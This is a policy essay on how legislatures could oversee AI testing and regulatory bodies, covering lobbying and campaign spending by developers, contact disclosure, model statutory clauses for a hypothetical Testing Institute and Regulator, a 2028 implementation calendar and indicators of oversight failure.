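Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology, under a board of six senators and six representatives split equally between the parties. The office produced some 750 studies before the new Republican majority, under Speaker Newt Gingrich, ended its funding in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding the office. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could revive the office by funding it.

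The old office would need changes to suit the new task. Its major studies often took more than a year. That pace would suit the lasting parts of a plan, such as risk thresholds, but a committee with 45 days to comment needs someone who can answer within a week.

GAO partly filled the gap in 2019 by setting up a science and technology team, which has since grown to more than 100 people. GAO's legal right to agencies' records would help it review a confidential draft. But if GAO helped improve a plan and later audited the results, it would be judging its own work. It is safer for GAO to do only the audit and for somebody else to review the draft.

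Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, serves both Houses. It is best known for short briefings on scientific subjects, from which members could learn what a model evaluation is. Judging whether the AI Security Institute has chosen the right evaluations is more like the work of the advisers whom the Treasury Committee placed inside the financial regulator.

In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, Luján says a new committee would let Congress "pull in expertise". The cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched in November, is a more modest way to do this. Its more than two dozen members plan to assess serious AI incidents quickly by drawing on their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. But some of those contacts may work for the company that caused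 the incident, and a caucus can't issue a subpoena to check what they say.

Two full-time specialists could manage the work. A 45-day consultation contains about 32 working days, so together they would have about 64 days to read a draft, question its authors and write comments. One adviser who spends half the week on other subjects would have 16. At $250,000 a year each, the two specialists would cost about 5 per cent of CAISI's present budget. In the break-even calculation, consultation was worthwhile when legislators caught 40 per cent of serious errors, but not when they caught 15 per cent. Two good advisers might well be enough to raise the share from 15 to 40 per cent.

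Filling these posts is harder than funding them, because developers can offer several times a congressional salary. A committee may therefore hire people who have just left a developer or hope to join one.

### What developers and their investors spend

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. According to an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, written after House Democrats formed an AI commission in December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were spending millions on new lobbying operations.

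Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It had $100 million by September 2026, about ten times CAISI's yearly budget. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*. The PAC spent more than $8 million in one congressional primary against Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law.

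Developers do not all want the same rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A company that backs stricter rules may still want them to suit its own methods, so its political spending also needs scrutiny.

Some of the money goes to people who may read CAISI's plans. Truthout reports that Ron Conway, a technology investor who also backs Leading the Future, joined his wife in giving $44,000 to Lofgren's fundraising committee and gave another $14,000 to her campaign. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley, where many donors work in technology, and the gifts don't show that she changed a position in response. Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, once worked for Microsoft and owns millions of dollars of its stock, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about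 House Democrats' AI panel's conflicts*. He says an independent manager controls his investments.

Spending doesn't guarantee results. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers strongly influenced their vote in November, and many of the winners had promised tighter rules. But a member who has just watched a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising may avoid an argument about a testing plan that few voters will hear of.

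### Developers' part in the state laws

OpenAI and Anthropic joined negotiations over Illinois's AI bill before it passed, according to a Capitol News Illinois report cited by Broadband Breakfast. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts. The reporter Rebecca Kern expects federal bills modelled on the state laws to meet less industry resistance because the companies were involved in the state negotiations.

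Despite developers' influence, the Illinois law still requires independent audits. In New York, however, the fines were cut sharply. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation, and the final law allows up to $1 million. Governor Hochul and legislators agreed on the changes in private talks after the vote, so it is hard to say how much developers contributed to the reduction.

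Bores has since mocked OpenAI for claiming to have supported bills that it lobbied against. A dated record of what the company asked for would settle that kind of dispute.

In 2023 US Senator Chuck Schumer organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums". Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, say the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators. The Senate published no full record, and the resulting report mostly recommended new funding. Hickok and Rotenberg also blame the secrecy for the failure of several bipartisan bills, but this is difficult to prove because Schumer says Republicans walked away from the negotiations.

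### A second place to lobby, or a way to expose bargains

Consulting the legislature on a draft plan gives a developer another chance to weaken it. If the body has refused to drop a test, the company can appeal to a committee chair who faces an expensive campaign, because officials give more weight to a chair's letter than to a company's. The history of the atomic energy committee shows that companies will use such a route.

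But developers can influence the plan even if legislators don't see it. CAISI and the AI Security Institute always have a reason to make small concessions to developers in return for access. Developers bargain with the rest of the executive too. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures. A committee that sees a draft can ask why a test has been dropped, and being asked may be enough to make officials more careful about what they concede.

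The break-even calculation can include both effects. In its first case, consultation has a margin of 0.8 before allowing for bad advice. That margin disappears if lobbying spoils more than about 8 per cent of the drafts that had no serious error.

Now suppose that, of the 70 drafts in every 100 without a serious error, 20 contain a harmful concession that a developer obtained privately. Only 50 are then sound, and the loss from lobbying is 0.5 × w × 15, or 7.5w. The amount of lobbying the process can tolerate depends on how many of these concessions the committee finds and reverses.

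| Concessions reversed | Extra harm prevented | Consultation pays if lobbying spoils fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.2 × 0.1 × 15 = 0.3 | 15 per cent of sound drafts |
| 40 per cent | 0.2 × 0.4 × 15 = 1.2 | 27 per cent of sound drafts |

The comparison uses invented inputs, but it shows that consultation is a good defence against private bargains only if the committee can find them. The committee can rarely tell from a draft alone who asked for what.

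### Published contacts and reasons

A public record of contacts is therefore the most valuable safeguard. Ordinary American lobbying reports are inadequate because they name the chamber or agency contacted but not the person, and they are not due until 20 days after each quarter ends. A meeting on 2 January need not be reported until 20 April, 108 days later, when a 45-day consultation would be long over.

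An AI safety body could record each contact it has with a developer about its plan, and publish the date, the people present and the change the company wanted within five working days. The record has to start when officials begin writing the plan. Otherwise companies will make their requests before the first draft exists, and comparing drafts will not show what those requests changed. Trade secrets could go in a protected annex, but the fact that the meeting took place should stay public.

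The committee should keep the same record of its own contacts. In the United States, each House sets its own rules and can change them, so a statute can bind the AI safety body more firmly than it can bind legislators, but a committee could adopt this record-keeping rule for itself in January.

When the body adopts its plan, it should list in writing each important change since the draft, who proposed it and why the body agreed. Officials can still present a concession to a developer as their own change of mind, but a poorly explained change made three days after a developer's visit gives the committee something specific to ask about. The list should include changes that legislators requested, since a chair may be passing on a company's wishes.

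### Minority access, money and jobs

Members of the minority party need the draft on the same day as the chair, and the right to send their own comments. A right to be consulted is not enough. For example, the chair of the House Oversight Committee must consult its senior minority member before issuing a subpoena, but according to The National Law Review, this hardly limits the chair. A federal law also lets any seven members of that committee request information from an agency, but administrations have resisted such requests, and it is doubtful that members can enforce them in court. A statute for an AI safety body could include a similar right and specify how members can enforce it.

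Minority access works best when the parties disagree. It did little to restrain the atomic energy committee, and may do little on AI if both parties fear the same donors. University researchers and safety groups should therefore be able to see the public draft while the committee considers it.

After the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to give committee chairs only to members who refuse money from super PACs tied to the technology industry, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. Such a promise would achieve less than it seems to, because super PACs mostly buy advertising themselves, so a candidate can't refuse their help. Supreme Court rulings also prevent Congress from capping their spending. Party leaders could more usefully require chairs to disclose industry support when they comment on a plan,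 and to have a colleague handle comments about any company whose shares they own.

Most of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so a ban on hiring from developers would leave the body and its overseers less competent. A better rule would allow them to be hired but keep them out of decisions about their former employer for a year or two.

Restrictions on working for developers after leaving the legislature can be tighter. Former senators may not lobby Congress for two years, and former House members and senior staff face one-year limits, but all of them can immediately take a job with a developer and privately advise its lobbyists. For the few people who read draft test plans, a statute could bar paid work for any developer in the plan until the body has run those tests. Most tests would be over within months, so this would protect the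 important secrets in the plans without ending anyone's career. Staff should also have to report job talks with a developer as soon as the talks begin, because someone hoping for an offer may go easy on the company long before leaving.

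## Drafting the clauses: two worked examples and the signs of failure

Two imaginary bodies show how these rules fit together in a statute. The Testing Institute, part of a government department, examines frontier models with their developers' consent and has no power over companies. The Regulator is independent of ministers, supervises frontier developers and can suspend a model in an emergency. Both work to two-year plans. The model clauses use American terms, and the calendar after them shows what would change in a parliamentary system.

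### The Testing Institute

> **Clause 1.** Every two years the Director must write a plan that ranks the Institute's priorities, gives each one a dated target that an outsider can check, sets the rules for choosing models and tests, and lists the main work the Institute will not do.

The clause doesn't require a list of named models, because the list would soon be out of date. Ranking stops the Director from calling everything urgent, and the list of omissions helps a committee notice a subject that nobody plans to test. GAO's *Agencies' Strategic Plans Under GPRA* (1997), a guide for congressional staff, gives an example of a checkable target: raising the warning time for tornadoes from seven minutes to nine. The Institute's target might be to finish 80 per cent of its tests before the developer releases the model.

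A looser plan would leave the experts freer to adapt as the technology changes, and targets reward whatever is easy to count. The Institute could meet this target by rushing its tests, so the plan also needs a target for quality, such as how often an outside laboratory gets the same result.

> **Clause 2.** At least 20 days before the full draft, the Director must send an outline to the committees that write the Institute's governing law and its spending law, and offer their staff a meeting. Members of both parties must receive every document on the same day.

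Officials from two agencies told GAO for its 2012 guide that they had once consulted Congress only by sending a full draft, and had received little or no feedback. Both agencies had since begun consulting it earlier. An official at another agency sent only the mission and goals, which kept the discussion on broad policy. Committee staff also wanted to meet people with the authority to revise the plan, so the Director shouldn't send only a press officer.

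Sending the draft to a single committee would make it clearer who should reply. But the Institute also needs the spending committee's attention, and each House can name a lead committee in its own rules.

> **Clause 3.** The Director must send the draft to the committees, and publish it, on the day it goes to the White House for review. Comments close after 45 days. If a committee has not commented by then, the Director may go ahead.

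The White House would rather clear the draft before the committee sees it, but few officials would want to reopen the draft after clearance. Waiting does little harm because the old plan stays in force. Under the earlier break-even assumptions, allowing 45 days for comments and 30 for answers does 2.5 months × 0.1 = 0.25 units of harm. The expected benefit is 0.675 units even if the committee catches only 15 per cent of serious errors.

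If silence blocked the plan instead, legislators would have to take responsibility for it, but a chair who disliked the Institute could stop the plan by doing nothing.

> **Clause 4.** The Secretary decides the priorities and the Director decides the testing methods. Whoever decides a point must answer each comment on it in writing, with reasons, within 30 days after the comment period closes.

American agencies have had to do something similar. When they sent Congress a strategic plan in the 1990s, the White House budget office wanted the cover letter to list suggestions that ran contrary to the plan.

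Letting the Director decide everything might have prevented a change of mission like CAISI's in 2025, which is a good argument for it. But a Secretary who can dismiss the Director will probably get the priorities he or she wants anyway, so it's better for the Secretary to have to defend them openly.

> **Clause 5.** The Director may change the models, tests and staffing at any time, but must give the committees the reason within five working days. The Director must consult again before changing a priority or a target, or before moving more than 20 per cent of the budget in any 12 months.

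OMB already tells agencies to follow the consultation rules when they revise a strategic plan early. Setting the threshold as a percentage avoids disputes about whether a change is big enough to require consultation.

> **Clause 6.** Within 60 days after the end of each fiscal year, the Director must report to the committees on every target, every abandoned test and every refusal of access. The Secretary may attach comments but may not change the report. If the Institute opens or closes during a year, the Director must report on the part of the year in which it operated.

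The last sentence answers two questions in *Accountability requirements to consider when establishing a new “public entity”*, a checklist from New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General. A further question on the checklist is whether an auditor could test the reported information against an objective standard, which is another reason to set precise targets.

A Secretary who answers for the Institute can fairly ask to correct its mistakes before Congress reads them. Letting the Secretary attach comments allows this without letting the department remove bad news. For scientific review, which is a separate matter, the Institute could use the same internal checks as NIST's laboratories. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would apply those checks to CAISI's publications.

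> **Clause 7.** The annex may contain only trade secrets, classified results, unfixed flaws and details of coming tests. Up to 12 people, including members of both parties and at least two technical staff, may read it. The Director must publish how many of them read it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), each chamber has its own policies for protecting secrets and giving staff access to them. The statute can require the Institute to share the annex, but the House and Senate would still have to approve who reads it in their own chambers.

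The best reason for having no annex is that the Institute needs developers' consent to access their models, and a developer could withdraw it after a single leak. But without an annex, neither party in Congress could check whether the Institute had dropped a test to please that developer.

> **Clause 8.** The Institute's authority to start new programmes ends after five years unless Congress renews it. Its authority to test models does not end.

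The CAISI bill would end the whole statute after five years. This would put more pressure on Congress to review a mandate that may well be obsolete by then, but it would also let a developer remove the Institute's legal protections by delaying a single vote.

### The Regulator

Clauses 1, 2 and 5 can apply to the Regulator with little change. The Regulator needs different rules where its power over companies makes mistakes more harmful or lobbying more likely.

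> **Clause 9.** The Regulator's plan must also give its criteria for opening an investigation. It may not impose a duty on a company.

The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks how much power bills give ministers, calls "mandatory guidance" a contradiction in terms. It wants anything with legislative effect to go before Parliament. By the same reasoning, the threshold at which the Regulator may suspend a model belongs in formal rules. Rules take longer to change than the plan, which matters if a dangerous model turns out to need less computing power than expected, but the Regulator can use its emergency power until the rules are changed.

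> **Clause 10.** The Regulator must send the draft to the committees 15 days before publishing it. The comment period for everyone ends 60 days after the committees receive the draft. If a committee has not commented by then, the Regulator may go ahead.

Developers have more at stake here than in the Institute's plan and will respond quickly, so the committees get a head start. A member could pass the draft to a favoured company, giving it two weeks' advantage over its rivals. If that happens, the Regulator should publish the draft at once.

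The case for requiring Congress's approval is also stronger, because the Regulator can shut down a product that millions of people use. But Congress will already have approved that power in the Act. Requiring a second approval every two years would let either House leave the Regulator without a current plan.

> **Clause 11.** The Regulator adopts the plan and answers comments under clause 4. No official or legislator may direct the Regulator on how to treat a particular company. The Regulator must keep requests about particular companies separate from comments on the plan, and publish those requests when the case closes.

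*Creating a new public body*, official guidance from New Zealand's Legislation Design and Advisory Committee, supports arguments both for and against independence. It recommends an independent body, which ministers can't direct, when public confidence depends on distance from ministers. But it prefers a department under a minister for "substantive coercive powers", such as running prisons, and for subjects with high political expectations and serious risks. Suspending a frontier model fits the criteria for a department well.

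An elected minister would be easier to hold responsible for a bad suspension. But a minister could also use the power against a company that had criticised the government, which seems the greater danger when the power covers so few companies. In the United States, Executive Order 14215 would still require the Regulator to send its plan to the White House for clearance, so clause 3's rule on sending the draft the same day should also apply.

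> **Clause 12.** The Regulator may suspend a model for up to 45 days. It must send the committees the order, with the facts and reasons for it, within three days, and an update every 30 days. It may renew the order once, for up to 90 days, but only after making a new finding based on the current facts.

The updates are modeled on the rules for emergency loans by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, it must tell two committees within seven days who received a loan, why and on what terms, and then update them every 30 days. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Reports to Congress Pursuant to Section 13(3)* (2026) shows that it was still filing these updates in March, April and May 2026 on lending it set up in response to COVID-19, so an agency can evidently keep up a short reporting cycle for years.

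If the Federal Reserve's chair asks in writing, only the committees' chairs or senior minority members may see the borrowers' names. Hiding the name of a suspended model would make less sense, since its users would notice the suspension within minutes. A secret order would protect a company whose model turned out to be safe, but only if the model was still unreleased. The annex should therefore hold the technical evidence and the names of unreleased models. Members can wait until the order ends to read the full file, which they could use to press for a particular verdict while the case is open.

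The Regulator's annual report should follow clause 6 and also include how many licences the Regulator refused, how many deadlines it missed and how each order ended. Companies may object that these figures identify them. When there are only a handful of developers, the figures sometimes will, and the Regulator can move those figures to the annex.

> **Clause 13.** Every three years the government's auditor must report to Congress on the Regulator's work, including every emergency order. The Regulator's powers do not expire.

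The Lords committee makes the best argument for an expiry date, because it judges a power by what any future government could do with it. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* notes that the draft's transparency and audit duties for developers would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. But if the Regulator's emergency power lapsed, the executive could still restrict models through export controls, as it did in June 2026, without giving any of the notices in clause 12. It is safer to keep the power and let each order made under it expire.

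### A calendar for 2028

Suppose legislators pass both Acts in 2027. The table shows the Regulator's steps over the following year. The Institute's committees would receive its draft on 15 February, at the same time as everyone else, and comments on it would also close on 31 March.

| Date in 2028 | Congress | Westminster-style parliament |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Committees receive the outline, and staff from both parties meet the Regulator | One select committee receives the outline, and its staff meet the Regulator |
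| 31 January | Committees and the White House receive the draft | The committee and the minister receive the draft |
| 15 February | The Regulator publishes the draft without its annex | The same |
| 31 March | Comments close | Comments close, and opposition members may send their own |
| 28 April | The Regulator adopts the plan and publishes its answers | The same |
| 1 May | The plan takes effect, two weeks before the House can begin debating spending bills | The plan takes effect, and the Commons debates the answers within the month |
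| 5 June | The Regulator moves 8 per cent of its budget from biological to cyber testing, and tells committees why by 12 June | The same |
| 7 August | The Regulator suspends a model, and committees receive the order by 10 August | The same, although members are away for the summer |
| 6 September | Committees receive the first 30-day update | The committee receives the update, and both Houses, back since 4 September, debate the order |
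| 12 September | No vote | Both Houses vote on a renewal |
| 21 September | The Regulator renews the order after a new finding | The order lapses unless both Houses have approved its renewal |
| 29 November | The annual report is due | The report was due on 30 May, because the financial year ended on 31 March |
| 20 December | The renewed order ends | The same, if both Houses approved it |

The June change needs no consultation, but moving another 13 per cent in October would take the total past the limit in clause 5.

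A British drafter should start the consultation in the autumn, so that the Regulator can adopt its plan before the financial year begins on 1 April. The larger difference is who controls the committee. In Congress, the president's opponents may hold the majority, so the Regulator needs protection from a committee that stalls. In a parliament, the government's own party usually has the majority, so the committee is more likely to send mild comments. Opposition members therefore need the right to send their own, and the Commons should debate the Regulator's answers.

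The parliamentary version of clause 12 has a different last sentence: "A minister must put any renewal to a vote before the order lapses, and it has no effect unless both Houses approve it." The suspension therefore ends if Parliament does nothing. Congress could write a similar rule only by requiring a new law for every renewal, and such a law would rarely pass in time.

British law already requires such votes for some urgent measures. Under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, emergency regulations lapse seven days after a minister lays them unless both Houses approve them, and the Houses can also amend them. The Act requires Parliament's recall if it is away for more than five days. A provision on urgent Treasury orders, reproduced by Better Regulation, allows 28 days, not counting time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued. The 45 days in clause 12 keep running while members are away,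 so a long break can't prolong a suspension. In this calendar, 45 days also leaves more than two weeks for a debate and a vote without a recall.

The government will normally win that vote, and voting on one company's product encourages lobbying. The vote is useful mainly because a minister has to explain the suspension in public. The Lords committee recommends an early debate on urgent measures and a later approval vote, so that other scrutiny committees have time to report. If they raise concerns, members can hold a second debate before they vote. The calendar therefore leaves six days between the debate and the vote.

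### Signs of failure

Each of these measures uses records that the clauses already require or that a committee's staff could easily keep. The warning levels are suggestions, since nobody has tested them.

| Sign | Measure | Warning level | Clause to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts arrive too late to change | Days between the start of White House or ministerial review and the committee's receipt of the draft | More than 0 | 3, or 2 if the outline was late |
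| Comments get no written answer | Share of comments without a reasoned answer after 30 days | More than 0 | 4 |
| Reports are overdue | Days late, for each report | More than 30 | 6 |
| Nobody opens the annex | Share of authorised readers who open it within 30 days | Below half | 7 |
| The plan is too vague to be wrong | Share of targets for which two auditors, working separately, agree what would count as failure | Below 80 per cent | 1 |
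| Company cases appear as "strategy" | Share of comments that name one company or fit only one | More than 10 per cent | 11 |

Officials can share a draft early and still have settled it among themselves, so staff should also count how many comments led to a change. Because a low count may only mean that the comments were poor, someone has to read the rejected comments and the answers to them. This also catches answers such as "noted", which would be included in a simple count of answers but give no reason.

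OMB's *Section 210—Public Reporting and Agency Submission Timeline* (2025) already requires agencies to email OMB a link whenever they publish a plan or report. A statute could add the committees to that email, which would help staff see when a document is late. Staff should also check the body's yearly budget request, where agencies must list any reports they consider outdated or duplicative, according to OMB's *Section 22—Communications with the Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2025). A body may use that list to try to end a report it would find awkward to write.

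If reminders fail, Congress can hold back money until the document arrives. It did this for fiscal year 2007 with the immigration service, which wanted to replace its paper files. The service then delivered its plans in May 2007, but GAO found that they fell short on five of nine key practices, and by 2011 the project had missed its milestones by more than two years. The money should depend only on delivery of the plan, because requiring a committee's approval would revive the committee veto that the Supreme Court ended.

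The evidence on secret annexes is discouraging. According to RCFP's *Psst, It's Classified. Don't Read It Before You Vote*, the Boston Globe found that only about a dozen of the 327 House members who voted for one intelligence bill had read its classified parts. Members had to make an appointment, leave their aides outside and promise not to discuss what they read. Some stayed away because they feared letting a secret slip in debate. When The Washington Times (2012) asked how many members had looked at a later bill's annex, a spokeswoman for the House intelligence committee couldn't say.

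NOTUS's *‘We Don’t Have the Full Picture’* describes the same frustration during a more recent fight over surveillance law, when staff couldn't help members understand the legislation. If the AI annex goes unread, the first fix is to let technical staff read it with their members. The body should also write a short public summary that members can safely quote.

Vagueness is harder to measure, because a plan can have every required heading and still commit the body to nothing. In 1997 GAO found that all but six of the draft plans it reviewed lacked at least one of the six required elements, and about a third lacked two or more. The September plans filled those gaps, but GAO found that many of their goals were not as focused on results as they could have been, and that some were hard to check against actual performance. A committee that checked only the headings would have concluded that the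 problem was solved. Asking two auditors what failure would look like takes longer, but it would show that a goal such as "strengthen our understanding of frontier risks" is too vague.

Comments that affect particular companies need the most judgement. A member may have good reason to mention one developer if it causes most of the serious incidents. Other comments name no company but may still favour one. For example, "Delay testing of models that control web browsers" could be sensible advice, or a favour to the only company about to release such a model. Staff should flag these comments before they know which member sent them, then compare them with the record of developers' contacts.
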